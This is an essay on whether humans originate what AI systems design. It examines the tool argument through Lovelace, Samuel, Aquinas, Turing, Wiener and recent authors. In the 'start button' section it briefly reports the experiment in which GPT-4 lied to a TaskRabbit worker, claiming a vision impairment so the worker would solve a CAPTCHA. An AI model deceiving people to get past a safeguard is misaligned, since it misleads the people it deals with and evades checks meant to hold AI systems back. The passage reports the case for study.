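# Whether humans are the "ultimate cause" of what AI systems design: the tool argument and its limits

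## The question and the argument that humans are the ultimate cause

When an AI system designs a machine part or finds a proof, people disagree about where the result came from. Some hold that the true source is the humans who built and used the system, and that the system is an instrument, like a lathe or a calculator. Others hold that the system can itself be the source. The historian Yuval Harari takes the second view, describing AI as "not a tool, it is an agent". In *AI is not an agent*, Margaryan (2025) quotes that line and rejects it, arguing that a person uses an AI system to act on something for their own purposes, and that the agency stays with the person.

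Suppose engineers build an AI model, A, which writes the training code for a second model, B. One of the engineers then asks B to design a pump housing, the casing around a pump's moving parts, and specifies the pressure it must hold and its weight limit. B returns a shape that works and that no engineer had thought of. The disagreement is over who originated the housing.

Here, an originator is the person or thing to which the content of an output properly traces back. A courier who delivers a blueprint is not its originator, because the courier only passed it on. The candidates for the housing's originator include the engineers, model A, model B and the many people whose writing was used to train the models. The housing may also have no originator.

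Some of the disagreement depends on how such models are made. To make a model like B, developers set up a large network of adjustable numbers, called weights, and run a procedure that adjusts them until the network scores well on some objective. Nobody programs the model line by line. For a language model, the first objective is usually to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of largely human writing. In the reward training that follows, the model produces answers, which are scored, and the procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores may come from human judges or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests.

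Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, describes machine learning as the reverse of older programming, since people supply the data and the goal, and training computes the method. One of Hilbert's examples is the system that the AI company DeepMind trained to play Atari video games. The researchers gave it the pixels on the screen and a reward to maximise, and through training the system itself discovered a strategy of digging tunnels.

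Engineers use "agent" to mean a model connected to software that lets it act. It can run a program, read the result and choose a next step, repeatedly, in pursuit of a goal. Carro (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, grades such systems by who chooses the goal and the means. At the low end a person chooses both, in the middle the person sets the goal and the AI picks the means, and at the high end the AI chooses both. Model B belongs in the middle. Margaryan's definition of an agent is much more demanding, since it requires forethought, intentionality and a capacity for self-reflection, which Margaryan denies to current machines. "Autonomy" is also ambiguous. In computer science, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), it tends to mean the ability to carry out complex tasks for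 long periods without a human in the loop, whereas a moral philosopher may mean acting on one's own authentic thoughts and motivations. So even if B is an autonomous agent in the engineers' sense, it doesn't follow that B originated the housing.

### Cause, credit and answerability

Someone who asks where the housing came from may want to know what caused it, who deserves credit for it, or who is responsible if the pump bursts. People often give these questions a single answer, but they should be answered separately.

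A person can cause something without deserving credit for it. IAI's *Big Tech is wrong* contrasts Jackson Pollock's painting *Autumn Rhythm* with the splashes left on a warehouse floor after someone accidentally knocks over some pots of paint. The two might look alike, and the clumsy person is the most direct human cause of the splashes, but nobody would call that person their author.

Answerability means being the one whom others can ask to justify, correct or make good an output. Camargo (2026), in *It Is Not My Code Anymore*, separates it from production with a hypothetical case. A developer asks a language model for a new feature, the model writes a division by zero into the code, and the developer approves the change after an inattentive look. The program then crashes during enrolment, and a student cannot enrol. Camargo concludes that the model produced the faulty expression and that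 the developer's review did not change this. Who should have caught the fault and who must now get the student enrolled are separate questions, and their answers may differ. Tracing the expression back through the model's training data lengthens the causal history, but holding a particular person responsible still requires a relevant contribution, a duty that applied to that person, and evidence connecting the two.

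The usual philosophical conditions for moral responsibility support the same conclusion. A person must have a causal connection to the outcome, must have been able to foresee what might follow, and must have acted freely. An engineer who helped build model A has a causal connection to every housing that B designs, but may meet the foresight condition for almost none of them.

In 4TU.Ethics' *Responsible AI* (2025), Yuval Temam uses a knife to illustrate a rule of thumb that covers most cases involving familiar tools. The user is responsible for what the knife does if it was fit for its purpose, and otherwise the maker is responsible. Temam doubts that the rule carries over smoothly to systems whose workings neither user nor maker understands. This worry is known as the responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm but no human had enough control or knowledge to be fairly blamed. Even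 where the rule works perfectly, it determines who is answerable for a carving, not who thought of its shape.

Hilbert wants courts to trace the human decisions behind an AI system and divide liability among the people who made those decisions. This legal proposal could be sound even if model B, rather than a human, originated the housing.

### Proximate, ultimate and but-for causes

A but-for cause is something without which the result would not have happened. In *Bostock v. Clayton Cty*, a 2020 employment case, the U.S. Supreme Court majority explained the test as changing one thing at a time to see whether the outcome changes. It conceded that the test can sweep widely, because events often have several but-for causes. Without the engineers, there would be no model A, and therefore no model B and no housing. But there would also be no housing without A's training code, the engineer's request,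 or the electricity supply. The engineers are therefore a but-for cause of the housing, but the test does not distinguish them from the other causes.

The but-for test also misses some causes. In a standard example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), one assassin shoots a dictator while a second, who would otherwise have fired, holds back. The dictator would have died even without the first assassin's shot, but that shot still killed him. Likewise, if a rival firm stood ready to produce the identical housing, the engineers' work would fail the test but still be a cause of the housing that exists.

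The proximate cause, here model B's run of design work, is the one nearest to the result. In this dispute, people use "ultimate cause" to mean the earliest cause in the chain that they hold to account for the result. Without the condition about accountability, the search would continue past the engineers to their teachers and the teachers' parents, so anyone who stops at the engineers needs a reason for stopping there.

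In biology, "proximate cause" and "ultimate cause" have other meanings, which the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr made famous in 1961. As Laland, Sterelny and colleagues explain in *Cause and Effect in Biology Revisited* (2011), Mayr's proximate cause is an immediate mechanical influence, such as the effect of day length on a hormone in a bird's brain. His ultimate cause is a historical explanation of why the bird has the trait, often in terms of natural selection. Understanding migration requires knowing both how birds time their journeys and why migrating benefits them. Mayr thought biologists had many needless heated arguments because they treated these two answers as rivals. In this sense, natural selection can be the ultimate cause of a bird's migration while the flight is still credited to the bird.

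Nesse (2018), in *Tinbergen's four questions*, reports that the associations of "ultimate" led Mayr to recommend "evolutionary explanations" instead. Laland and colleagues, in *More on how and why*, welcomed a proposal to abandon the term altogether, partly because it glorifies one kind of explanation over another. The same problem arises in the AI dispute, where "ultimate cause" can sound like "real cause" before anyone has argued that they mean the same thing.

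Biology illustrates a second problem, which is that causes can run in both directions. Peacocks' tails evolve in response to peahens' preferences, and the preferences evolve in response to the tails. Laland and colleagues point out that in such cases it is ambiguous where the process started. Similarly, if the engineer at the design office sees B's first draft, changes the weight limit, gets a second draft and changes the request again, there may be no clear earliest cause of the final shape.

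Lawyers use "cause" in yet another sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, Anglo-American courts conventionally ask two questions about a defendant and a harm. The first is whether the defendant's conduct was a cause in fact, which courts mainly test by asking whether the harm would have occurred but for that conduct. The second is whether it was a "proximate cause", a term that is harder to define and that the U.S. Supreme Court (2014) wrote "defies easy summary". For instance, a later person's free and deliberate wrongdoing can relieve an earlier actor of liability even if the harm would not have occurred without the earlier act.

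The frankest explanation of this second question is Judge Andrews's dissent in *Palsgraf v Long Is. R.R. Co*. A railway guard in New York pushed a passenger aboard a moving train, and the passenger's parcel of fireworks fell and exploded. The explosion knocked over some scales farther along the platform, which injured Helen Palsgraf. Cardozo (1928) ruled for the railroad because the guard's conduct was no wrong towards someone standing so far away, and he considered causation irrelevant. Andrews thought the case depended on causation, and said that the law stops tracing events at some point for reasons of convenience and public policy: "This is not logic. It is practical politics." His example was a fire that a negligent railroad starts and that burns two neighbouring houses. Under New York's rule, one owner could recover damages and the other could not, although the railroad had caused both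 losses. A court can therefore decline to call an AI company's conduct the proximate cause of some harm without finding that the company didn't cause it.

### Existence dependence and content dependence

"The housing depends on the engineers" can mean two things. One is existence dependence, where the result would not exist without the cause. The other is content dependence, where the features of the result vary with those of the cause.

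A closely related distinction appears in the work of the philosopher David Lewis. In 1973 Lewis proposed that an actual event *e* causally depends on another actual event *c* if and only if *e* would not have occurred without *c*. This definition concerns only whether events happen. Lewis's theory from 2000 also covers when and how they happen. It holds that *c* influences *e* if a substantial range of slightly different versions of *c* would have brought about correspondingly different versions of *e*. Either kind of dependence can occur without the other. Suppose someone swallows poison after a large dinner, and the full stomach makes the death slower and more painful. Without the dinner, the person would still have died, but faster and with less pain.

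The housing depends on the engineers for its existence, since without them there would be no models and no design. The source of its content is harder to trace. The request had some effect, since the walls would presumably have been thicker if the engineer had asked for twice the pressure, but a great many shapes would have satisfied the request. The writing in B's training data probably matters more, because much of what B can do with pumps comes from what people wrote about pumps and materials. Small changes in how model A was built might well have altered the final shape too, as small changes early in a long process often do. But the engineers could not have said how, and could not have used those changes to steer B towards this shape or away from it. Content dependence comes in degrees, and a cause can affect the content of a result without anyone having put that content there.

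### The tool argument

The argument that humans originate whatever an AI system produces is older than the field of AI. Ada Lovelace and the computer scientist Arthur Samuel were among its early proponents. The argument has four steps.

1. Every chain of causes that leads to an AI output begins with a human act.
2. Whoever starts a chain of causes causes what comes at its end.
3. Whatever acts only because something else set it going is a tool.
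4. A tool originates nothing.

Therefore, humans are the originators of whatever AI systems produce.

Applied to the housing, the argument is that the engineers caused it because they began the chain when they built A. A and B acted only because someone set them going, so they are tools. Since tools originate nothing, only the engineers can be the ultimate cause.

The current form of the first step comes from Hilbert. A human picks the objective before any learning can start, other people choose the data and the setting in which the system runs, and a user types the request. Hilbert concludes that the chain of intention from objective to output is unbroken. The pump case complicates this slightly, because model A may have written B's objective into the training code, but Hilbert could reply that A was still serving a goal inherited from the engineers. Hilbert allows a narrow exception for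 a machine able to rewrite all of its own objectives, leaving no inherited human intention in them, but regards this as speculation. To reject step 1, a critic would have to identify an output whose chain does not begin with a human act. Self-modifying systems, which change their own code or weights, are the obvious source of such an output.

Step 2 draws on a common way of explaining events. Historians trace a war back through its causes and hold the first event in the chain responsible. On Lewis's theory, any event that starts a chain of dependence is a cause of the event at its end. A single clear case in which someone starts a chain but does not cause its last link would refute the step as stated.

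The word "tool" may have different meanings in the last two steps. *Beyond AI-Generated Labels* (2026) explains that nobody labels a photograph "camera-generated" or a document "Microsoft-Word-generated" because the tool contributes no creative or conceptual input. If that is what makes something a tool, step 4 is close to true by definition. But in step 3, a thing counts as a tool because something else set it going, which leaves open what it contributes once it is running. Model B could be a tool in this second sense and still have contributed the shape of the housing. To reject step 3, a critic needs an example of something that acts only because something else set it going but is still more than a tool. A critic of step 4 needs a tool whose output has some content that traces back to the tool and to none of the people who made or used it.

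One can also call AI systems tools without accepting that humans are the ultimate cause of what those systems design. *An Agent or a Tool?* (2025) recommends the tool view largely because it is more practical and accurate, and because it turns questions about what AI should do into questions about what people should do with it. This advice is about how to think of the systems and doesn't settle who first arrived at the housing's shape.

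Steps 1 and 2 make humans a cause of the output, and steps 3 and 4 rule out the AI system as an originator. Concluding that humans are the originators also requires two unstated assumptions, that every output has an originator and that humans are the only remaining candidates. Some philosophers deny the first. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) surveys several positions, including the view that generative AI produces authorless works. If something similar holds for engineering, the pump housing has many causes, and perhaps someone who is accountable for its leaks, but no originator.

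## The case that humans originate whatever machines produce

### Lovelace on the Analytical Engine

The classic statement that machines are not originators comes from Ada Lovelace's *Notes by the Translator*, which she added to her 1843 English translation of an account of the Analytical Engine. The English inventor Charles Babbage began designing this mechanical general-purpose computer, controlled by punched cards, in the 1830s, but nobody ever finished building it. Lovelace wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do only tasks for which people can already spell out the instructions. In her view, it can work through a mathematical analysis it is given but cannot anticipate a truth, and its job is to help people use what they already know.

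Lovelace wrote this to head off exaggerated ideas about the engine, but she made large claims for it in the same notes. If someone could express the relations between musical pitches in the engine's notation, it might compose elaborate pieces of any length. It might also correctly calculate quantities that human calculators kept getting wrong. Three astronomers had calculated about 295 coefficients describing irregularities in the Moon's motion, and their results agreed exactly on only 101. People could even run arbitrary rules on the engine and get results they would not otherwise have thought to look for, though Lovelace expected little more than amusement from that.

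The person who sets up the machine doesn't have to know the answer beforehand. Babbage's earlier Difference Engine needed starting values that a person had already calculated, whereas the Analytical Engine needs only arbitrary numbers and the right order of operations. Lovelace's most detailed example is a sequence called the Bernoulli numbers. A single rule gives each number from the ones before it, so the engine feeds each result back in to get the next. The first number is 1/6, and the second is 3/10 − 2 × 1/6, which is −1/30. The engine could continue to numbers that no human had calculated, but a human had to derive the rule and arrange the cards, which fixed every later value.

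So when Lovelace denied that the engine originates anything, she can't have meant that it never produces anything new to us. The most sensible reading is that whoever works out the whole method originates the results, including results that person has never seen. This is reasonable for the Bernoulli numbers but harder to say about model B and the pump housing, because B acquired its method for designing housings in training and no engineer worked it out.

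### Samuel's subsidiary intentions

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener attacked the assumption that machines cannot be original, partly because it led people to dismiss the dangers of automation. Arthur Samuel, who had written a program that learned to play checkers better than he could, replied in *Science* that same year. He argued that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in" (quoted in Today in Science History, *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*).

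According to Samuel, any intentions a machine seems to have are either the programmer's, specified in advance, or "subsidiary intentions" derived from them by rules that the programmer also specified. The second category covers behaviour the programmer didn't foresee. Suppose a programmer wants a checkers program to win, and writes a procedure that makes it favour the kinds of position that have led to wins. In one game the program gives up a piece to get a stronger position ten moves later. The programmer never thought of this sacrifice and might have advised against it. But the program used the programmer's procedure to pursue the programmer's goal, so on Samuel's account the intention behind the sacrifice derives from the programmer's. Similarly, if B adds a rib to the housing to stiffen a wall, that apparent aim derives from the engineer's request for a housing that holds a certain pressure.

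However, we don't usually treat human helpers this way. If a client asks an architect for a house with daylight in every room, and the architect thinks of putting a courtyard in the middle, the courtyard serves the client's purpose but the architect gets the credit. An idea therefore doesn't belong to someone just because it derives from their goal. Samuel also needs the claim that the machine has no will, so that the subsidiary intention can only belong to the human. He defended it by saying that anyone who disagrees must either believe in magic or believe that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines. This leaves out a third position, that a machine could contribute a design without having a will.

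Another problem is that the phrase "rules specified by the programmer" fits a checkers program better than it fits B. B's developers specified a training procedure, which produced the weights that determine which shape B proposes. Samuel could count the training procedure as the relevant rule. But then "put in" would cover anything that results from a process people set up, even if they had no idea where it would lead, and it would be hard to imagine any output that would count against the claim.

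Samuel's position did not depend on a low opinion of computers. Two decades later, commenting on a 1952 paper by Wiener, Samuel (1981) expected computers to take over many tasks that Wiener had thought beyond them. He still endorsed Wiener's early conclusion that machines are dangerous because of the human stupidities they embody, not because they have a will of their own, and he complained that Wiener's later followers were "flaying the computer for man's failings". An impressive new AI result would therefore not have changed his mind by itself.

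### The carpenter and the axe

The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas gives the tool view a more careful account of what a tool contributes. He distinguished principal causes, which work by their own power, from instrumental causes, which work because a principal cause moves them. When a carpenter makes a couch with an axe, the carpenter is the principal cause and the axe is the instrument.

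The axe cuts because it is sharp, but it makes a couch only because the carpenter's skill directs it. These two actions happen together, because the axe helps to make the couch by cutting. In Aquinas's mature view, the whole couch comes from both the carpenter and the axe, in different ways, rather than part of it coming from each. A defender of the tool view can therefore accept that a machine makes a real and even indispensable contribution, while still giving the human the leading role.

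Davison (2024), in *Tools are for the worker*, applies this theory to machine learning. He argues that an instrument, by definition, acts only because an agent moves it, and that in machine learning the human makers and users hold the primary position. Following Aquinas and later Thomists, he adds that people can do things with instruments that they could not do without them, so calling machine learning an instrument does not belittle it. He concludes, with Aquinas, that tools are for the worker and should serve human ends.

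Model B meets the test in Davison's definition, at least in the pump case. B does nothing until it receives a request, and if another program sends the request, a person presumably started that program. B also seems to have two actions. Its own action is to turn an input into an output according to its weights, and this counts as designing a pump housing only because an engineer wants one and will use the result.

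Another part of Aquinas's theory is harder to apply. He held that an effect resembles its principal cause and not its instrument, as a couch resembles the plan in the carpenter's mind and not the axe. But the housing resembles no plan in the engineer's mind, because the engineer had only a pressure, a weight limit and a purpose. A Thomist could answer that the housing matches the engineer's specification, or that its form comes from the human knowledge in B's training data. The first answer weakens the resemblance a great deal, since thousands of different housings would match the specification equally well. The second makes many people the principal cause, and most of them never had a pump in mind.

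Aquinas also used the word "instrument" in both a strict and a loose sense. In the strict sense, an instrument, such as a saw, gets no source of motion of its own from whatever moves it. In the loose sense, an instrument is anything that moves something else while being moved itself. Aquinas counted the human mind as an instrument in this loose sense, because God moves it, though it also moves itself. So something can act under another's influence and still be a source of what it does. The tool argument therefore rules out B as an originator only if B is an instrument in the strict sense.

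Unlike the saw, which retains none of the carpenter's skill when the carpenter puts it down, B keeps lasting abilities from its training that any later user can draw on. A defender might compare these abilities to the sharpness of the blade, which the toolmaker put there and which does nothing until somebody picks up the tool. I think the comparison is fair up to a point, but it has an awkward consequence for the defender. If B's skill at finding workable shapes corresponds to the saw's sharpness, then finding the shape belongs to the action that B performs by its own form, and the engineer supplies the purpose.

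### The start button

Calderonio, a researcher in law and computing, offers a modern version of the idea that an instrument must be moved in *The Start Button Problem* (2025). The paper begins with an experiment in which the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation, gave OpenAI's model GPT-4 access to a server and a browser. When the model encountered a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, the researchers suggested that it hire a human through the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit. The worker asked whether GPT-4 was a robot. After a further prompt to reason, the model replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. The researchers had prompted the model twice but had not told it to lie, so Calderonio asks whether the lie was the machine's own action.

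His thought experiment replaces the model with a fully automated car factory. A human presses a start button at the beginning of each production cycle and does nothing else. The factory then runs until it builds a car or fails.

In the normal cycle, the robots assemble, paint and test the car as planned. Calderonio considers it reasonable to hold the person who pressed the button responsible for the car, because without that button press there would be no car.

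In the other cycle, a part is missing. A conventional algorithm would halt, but these robots use machine learning and repurpose existing parts to make a substitute that was not in the blueprint. The finished car works but differs significantly from the design. Calderonio concedes that it may be too much to hold the person who pressed the button entirely responsible for this car, since they could neither foresee nor control the change. He still denies that the robots decided anything. Their program allowed for adaptation from the beginning, but only in pursuit of the goal set by pressing the button, so he sees improvising the part as a way of executing the command rather than an action of their own.

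This argument addresses whether the robots are agents but leaves open who came up with the makeshift part. Neither the person at the button nor whoever drew the blueprint came up with it. The programmers gave the robots the ability to improvise, but might learn of this part only by opening the bonnet of the finished car.

### Objections to the start button

Calderonio considers several objections. One is that a car factory is too specialised to stand for a general-purpose AI. He replies that even a factory that could build any object would still need someone to press the button and say what to build. Another is that the factory is merely automated, with every step fixed in advance. Calderonio answers that it counts as autonomous, because its robots determine the steps as they go, based on what they find, but that it still needs someone to press the button.

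A more serious objection is that people and animals respond to outside triggers too. Calderonio replies that an alarm clock may wake someone automatically, but that person can choose to stay in bed, whereas the factory can't ignore its button. He adds that an organism will do something even if nothing triggers it, while a program does nothing until it receives an input. The first point seems weaker, because programmers can make a machine refuse. Calderonio discusses a program with a clause that makes it disregard instructions at random, and says the will opposing the instruction is the programmer's. That is plausible for a clause somebody typed in. But when a trained model refuses a request its developers never considered, he would have to trace the refusal back through training, and he would face the same problem as Samuel with the checkers sacrifice.

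The second half of the reply is a claim about how current systems work, and Calderonio presents it that way. He allows that humans would lose their controlling role if a radically new architecture no longer needed outside activation after reaching a certain level of development. But the contrast with organisms may become less clear before then. Suppose someone starts a system once and leaves it running for ten years, and it repeatedly picks its next task from what it finds. Everything it does results from that one activation, but from the second year onwards an observer would see something that acts without being prompted.

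Some researchers describe AI systems as agents to whom people delegate tasks. Calderonio considers pressing a button to be activation, not delegation. In delegation as usually understood, the person who takes on a task accepts it to some degree, and receives both the power to do it and responsibility for it. Calderonio notes that responsibility does not transfer if the delegate was forced. Since the factory cannot refuse, he thinks responsibility stays with the human.

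The objection most relevant to the question of origin is that large models show emergent behaviour, meaning abilities that nobody programmed. If an ability isn't in the instructions, perhaps it originates in the machine. Calderonio compares machines with children and argues that parents stop being responsible once their children become independent, but an AI system never becomes independent because it always needs activation and an input. However, a machine could need an input and still be the source of the new behaviour, just as a novelist who writes only when an editor commissions a book is still the book's author.

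Calderonio then applies the argument to a commander who activates an autonomous weapon that kills the wrong person. The commander chose to activate the weapon and could foresee that it might make mistakes, so Calderonio holds the commander morally responsible. By the end of the paper he says that whoever presses the button takes on full responsibility for the output, which is stronger than his earlier remark about the redesigned car. The stronger claim relies on the idea that a person who knowingly starts an unpredictable process accepts the risk of what it does. He admits that harms appearing months or years later fit poorly into the existing categories of intent, fault and causation.

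Accepting a risk is a good reason to hold someone accountable for the result, but a much weaker reason to call them its originator. If an owner lets an aggressive dog off its lead and it bites someone, the owner is accountable for the bite even though the dog did the biting.

### Whose goals?

In *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popa looks at where a machine's goals come from rather than who starts it. Unlike Calderonio, she grants that some AI systems have minimal agency. She borrows a definition on which a minimal agent is a system distinct from its surroundings that does something by itself, according to a goal or norm. An AI system can meet all of these conditions, but the goal belongs to the people who researched, designed and approved it.

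Popa argues that when a system sets its own goals, these are sub-goals that help it achieve the goals its designers gave it. One of her examples is software that monitors a user's mental health. It might learn to recognise a warning sign that nobody listed for it and adopt the aim of getting the user to call a helpline, but that aim serves the human goal of improving the user's health. Popa's sub-goals play much the same role as Samuel's subsidiary intentions, but unlike Samuel, she can treat the machine as an agent.

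She contrasts this with animals, to which we can attribute the goals of survival and reproduction even if nobody gave them a purpose. She thinks the contrast holds even for artificial life forms that could reproduce. If scientists designed them to breed because that was cheaper than building each generation from scratch, the research project would still explain why they bred.

Popa thinks AI systems differ from simpler tools such as hammers. A hammer's shape makes its use obvious, but the causal chain inside a machine-learning system is long and partly unintelligible. She therefore argues for looking at goals. Investigators may be unable to reconstruct why a system took a particular step, but if its designers are open about what they built it to do, investigators can check whether its behaviour served that goal and respected other norms. In one of her cases, a robot toy learns to run around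 the apartment and injures a child. Running around may well have served the goal of entertaining the child, but it broke a safety norm that the designers should have built in. Popa places responsibility on the design and on any institutions that certified it.

This is a practical way to find out who should fix the toy, and it explains why it would be strange to say that B wants a lighter pump. But having a goal is a different contribution from thinking of a way to achieve it, and Popa's argument shows only that the goal belongs to humans. The engineer wanted a lighter housing before B produced one, but did not yet have the shape.

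### "Above all else a tool"

The Catholic Church has recently endorsed the tool view. In *Message of the Holy Father to participants in the Second Annual Conference*, addressed to a conference on AI and corporate governance, Pope Leo XIV (2025) repeated Pope Francis's phrase that AI is "above all else a tool". Leo called AI an exceptional product of human genius and said that tools, by definition, point to the human intelligence that made them and draw much of their ethical force from the intentions of the people who use them. He also warned against confusing access to data with intelligence, which in Catholic teaching involves an openness to ultimate questions about truth and goodness.

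The Catholic writer Christopher Reilly agrees that humans bear the moral responsibility, but finds the phrase too weak. In *Yes, AI Is a Tool, but It Is So Much More*, Reilly (2026) credits it with countering inflated claims about machines that rival humans. But he worries that we rarely judge tools such as hammers or vacuum cleaners to be good or bad in themselves, because we assume their moral direction comes entirely from whoever uses them. If people think of AI in the same way, companies can blame the user and escape judgement for the wide-ranging effects of what they built. Leo's wording partly guards against this because it mentions makers as well as users, but the slogan alone does not. Reilly's objection concerns which humans the word "tool" brings to mind, and does not challenge the human origin of AI output.

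### Supplying the purpose and supplying the content

The view that humans originate whatever machines produce is strongest when it explains why the output has a purpose. A piece of metal with an odd arrangement of ribs is a good pump housing only because somebody needs to hold water at a certain pressure. People supply both that need and the standard for judging the shape. The view also explains why an investigation into a burst pump should trace the failure back to people, and that explanation holds however capable the machines become.

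The argument relies most on the premise that whoever supplies the purpose and starts the process also supplies the content of the result. This is believable in Lovelace's example, because the cards and the starting numbers fix every digit. But the engineer could send the same request to B and to a rival company's model, and get back one housing with ribs and another with a double wall. The purpose and the button press would be the same both times, so neither could explain the difference, which would come from the models or from chance in how they ran. A defender of the view would then have to show that the people who made the models, or who wrote their training text, put the ribs in one housing and the double wall in the other.

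## The case that a machine can be the originator

### Turing's teacher and pupil

The English mathematician Alan Turing wrote *Intelligent Machinery*, a report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, in 1948. One of the objections he expected was that any intelligence a machine shows only reflects its creator's. He replied that this is like crediting a teacher with a pupil's discoveries. The teacher would be pleased that the teaching had worked, but would not claim the results without having communicated them to the pupil. The teacher might have foreseen roughly what the pupil would do, but not the details.

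This reply implies that a result belongs to the maker only if the maker already had it and passed it on. Having built, taught or started the thing that produced it is not enough. In the pump case, the engineer communicated a pressure and a weight limit to model B and can claim those features of the housing, but nobody communicated the ribs. If a drawing of nearly the same housing turned up in B's training data, the credit would go to whoever made the drawing, because B would only have passed it on. Evidence can settle whether a result was passed on, which gives this test an advantage over Samuel's claim that nothing comes out of a machine except what somebody put in.

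But the test gives stronger grounds for rejecting a teacher's claim to be the originator than for accepting a pupil's. Someone who teaches a child to multiply never communicates the answer to 283 × 47, so the teacher can't claim to have worked out 13,301. Still, it would be odd to call the child the originator of that answer. Lovelace's engine is in the same position as the child when it calculates the later Bernoulli numbers.

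A defender of the tool view might also object that a pupil arrives at school with a mind, whereas people made all of B. Turing partly answers this in his report. He proposed starting with "unorganised machines", networks of simple units connected more or less at random, and training them to do something useful. He thought an infant's cortex was a machine of this kind, so in his view the human pupil also starts as something that others have to organise.

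In the same report, Turing discusses self-modifying machinery. A computer can keep its instructions in the same storage as its numbers, so its own operations can alter the instructions. Turing found it natural to say that such a machine modifies itself, but warned that the phrase is strictly nonsense, because a full description of the machine already covers every state it can reach. This warning helps the tool view because it suggests that whoever fixed the original rules fixed everything that follows.

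Turing returned to this puzzle two years later. He wrote that the rules that change when a machine learns are less pretentious than the permanent ones and are meant to be valid only temporarily, and he suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States. The parallel supports his side more than he spelled out, because the Constitution sets the procedure for making amendments but does not determine their content. For example, the people who drafted it in 1787 did not write the 1920 amendment that guaranteed women the vote.

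### Turing's replies to Lovelace

That later discussion is in Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), which introduced what people now call the Turing test. In the test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The paper gives several replies to Lovelace's remark that the Analytical Engine could not originate anything, and they vary in quality.

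Turing argued that although Lovelace had no reason to think the machines of her day could originate anything, this does not show that no machine could. He added that the Analytical Engine was a universal machine, so with enough storage and speed and the right program it could have imitated any digital computer. If some digital computer can originate something, the engine could in a sense have done so too.

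Turing answered the complaint that machines never do anything really new by saying that perhaps nobody does. He asked who could be certain that their own original work had not grown from a seed planted by teaching, or from following well-known general principles. His reply doesn't prove that machines originate anything, because one could conclude that people don't either. But supporters of the tool argument can't draw that conclusion, since they hold that humans are the originators. If they say B fails a standard because of its training, they need that standard to be one a trained engineer can pass.

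Turing's best-known reply is that machines often took him by surprise. He admitted this was usually because he had done his own calculations in a hurry and made mistakes. He expected critics to say that the surprise came from a creative act of his own and was no credit to the machine. He answered that being surprised takes just as much of a creative act when the source is a person or a book. The book is an awkward example, because a book can surprise its reader without having originated any of its contents.

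Turing then makes a better point, that people underestimate machines because they assume that anyone who learns a fact sees all its consequences at once. If that were true, there would be no merit in working the consequences out. But someone can know the axioms of geometry for years without knowing most of the theorems. So even if the housing's design follows strictly from B's weights and the engineer's request, the people who supplied the request and set up the training did not thereby know the design.

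Turing also compared ideas to neutrons entering an atomic pile, an early type of nuclear reactor. In a small pile, each neutron causes a disturbance that soon dies away. In a pile above a critical size, the disturbance keeps growing. He thought most human minds were like the small pile, giving back on average less than one idea for each idea they receive, while a few could turn a single idea into a whole theory. He asked whether someone could build a machine that worked like those few. He admitted that the comparison was one of his "recitations tending to produce belief", not an argument. It still shows how a person might start a process and supply very little of what comes out of it, though a critic can reply that somebody also had to build the pile and load the fuel.

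Turing's remarks on learning machines near the end of the paper bear more directly on model B. He suggested building a simple "child machine" and educating it, partly with rewards and punishments. He noted that the teacher would often know very little about what was happening inside the pupil, which made it strange to insist that a machine can do only what we know how to order it to do.

Turing also saw that a teacher who uses only rewards and punishments can convey roughly no more bits of information than the number of rewards and punishments given. Twenty pass-or-fail scores, for instance, can pick out one possibility from about a million, and there are vastly more possible pump housings than that. So if the engineers had told B nothing about housings except a few scores, they could not have supplied the details of the shape. But Turing himself wanted other channels besides reward, and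 B also learned from an enormous quantity of human writing, which his limit doesn't rule out as the source of a detailed design.

### Surprise and origination

Delacroix objects in *Computing machinery, surprises and originality* that Turing changed the question when he replaced Lovelace's "originate" with "surprise". People can store and process only so much information, so things they failed to anticipate surprise them all the time. Some surprises make people question how they understand the world, but a rainbow can do that too, and it doesn't come from anyone trying to be original.

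One of Turing's own examples supports Lovelace. He had put a small program on the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds, and he defied anyone to predict its replies by studying earlier ones. Its answers would be new to everyone else, but because Turing had set up the program, it was no more an originator than Babbage's engine calculating the Bernoulli numbers.

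Delacroix replaces surprise with a more demanding criterion. A pupil who has mastered long division has what she calls operational autonomy, but originating something takes creative autonomy, which includes the ability to interpret a set of expectations and make them one's own. She applies this distinction to move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. No expert had anticipated the move's value, and it forced them to reconsider the game. Delacroix calls it "generative" but not original. It was only one of a great many legal moves, and it mattered because it upset the experts' shared assumptions. A sophisticated learning process and a vast number of possibilities to search were enough to produce it.

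Delacroix is right that surprise differs from origination, but her verdict on move 37 is harder to accept. Lee's own best moves were also chosen from the legal ones, just as every sonnet is one of the possible arrangements of letters. The experts' assumptions explain why the move mattered to them, but not how it was found. AlphaGo may well lack creative autonomy in her sense, but somebody or something found the move, and nobody at DeepMind had thought of it.

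### Machines that outplay their makers

Wiener argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that machines can and do go beyond some of their designers' limitations. His main evidence was game-playing programs. The simplest kind assigns fixed weights to factors such as captured pieces and mobility, and plays the highest-scoring move, so an opponent who finds a trick that beats it can use that trick forever. A learning program also periodically reviews past games, works out which weighting would have best fitted the wins, and adopts it. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, checkers programs were markedly better than their programmers. Opponents found their tactics and their weighting of strategy original, although humans had chosen the factors to be weighted.

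Wiener conceded that people may, in principle, be able to understand the behaviour of any machine they build, but he argued that they might do so only long after it had finished its task. This argument is mostly about control, because a person who doesn't know what a machine is doing can't tell when to stop it. It would need a further step to show that the machine can be an originator.

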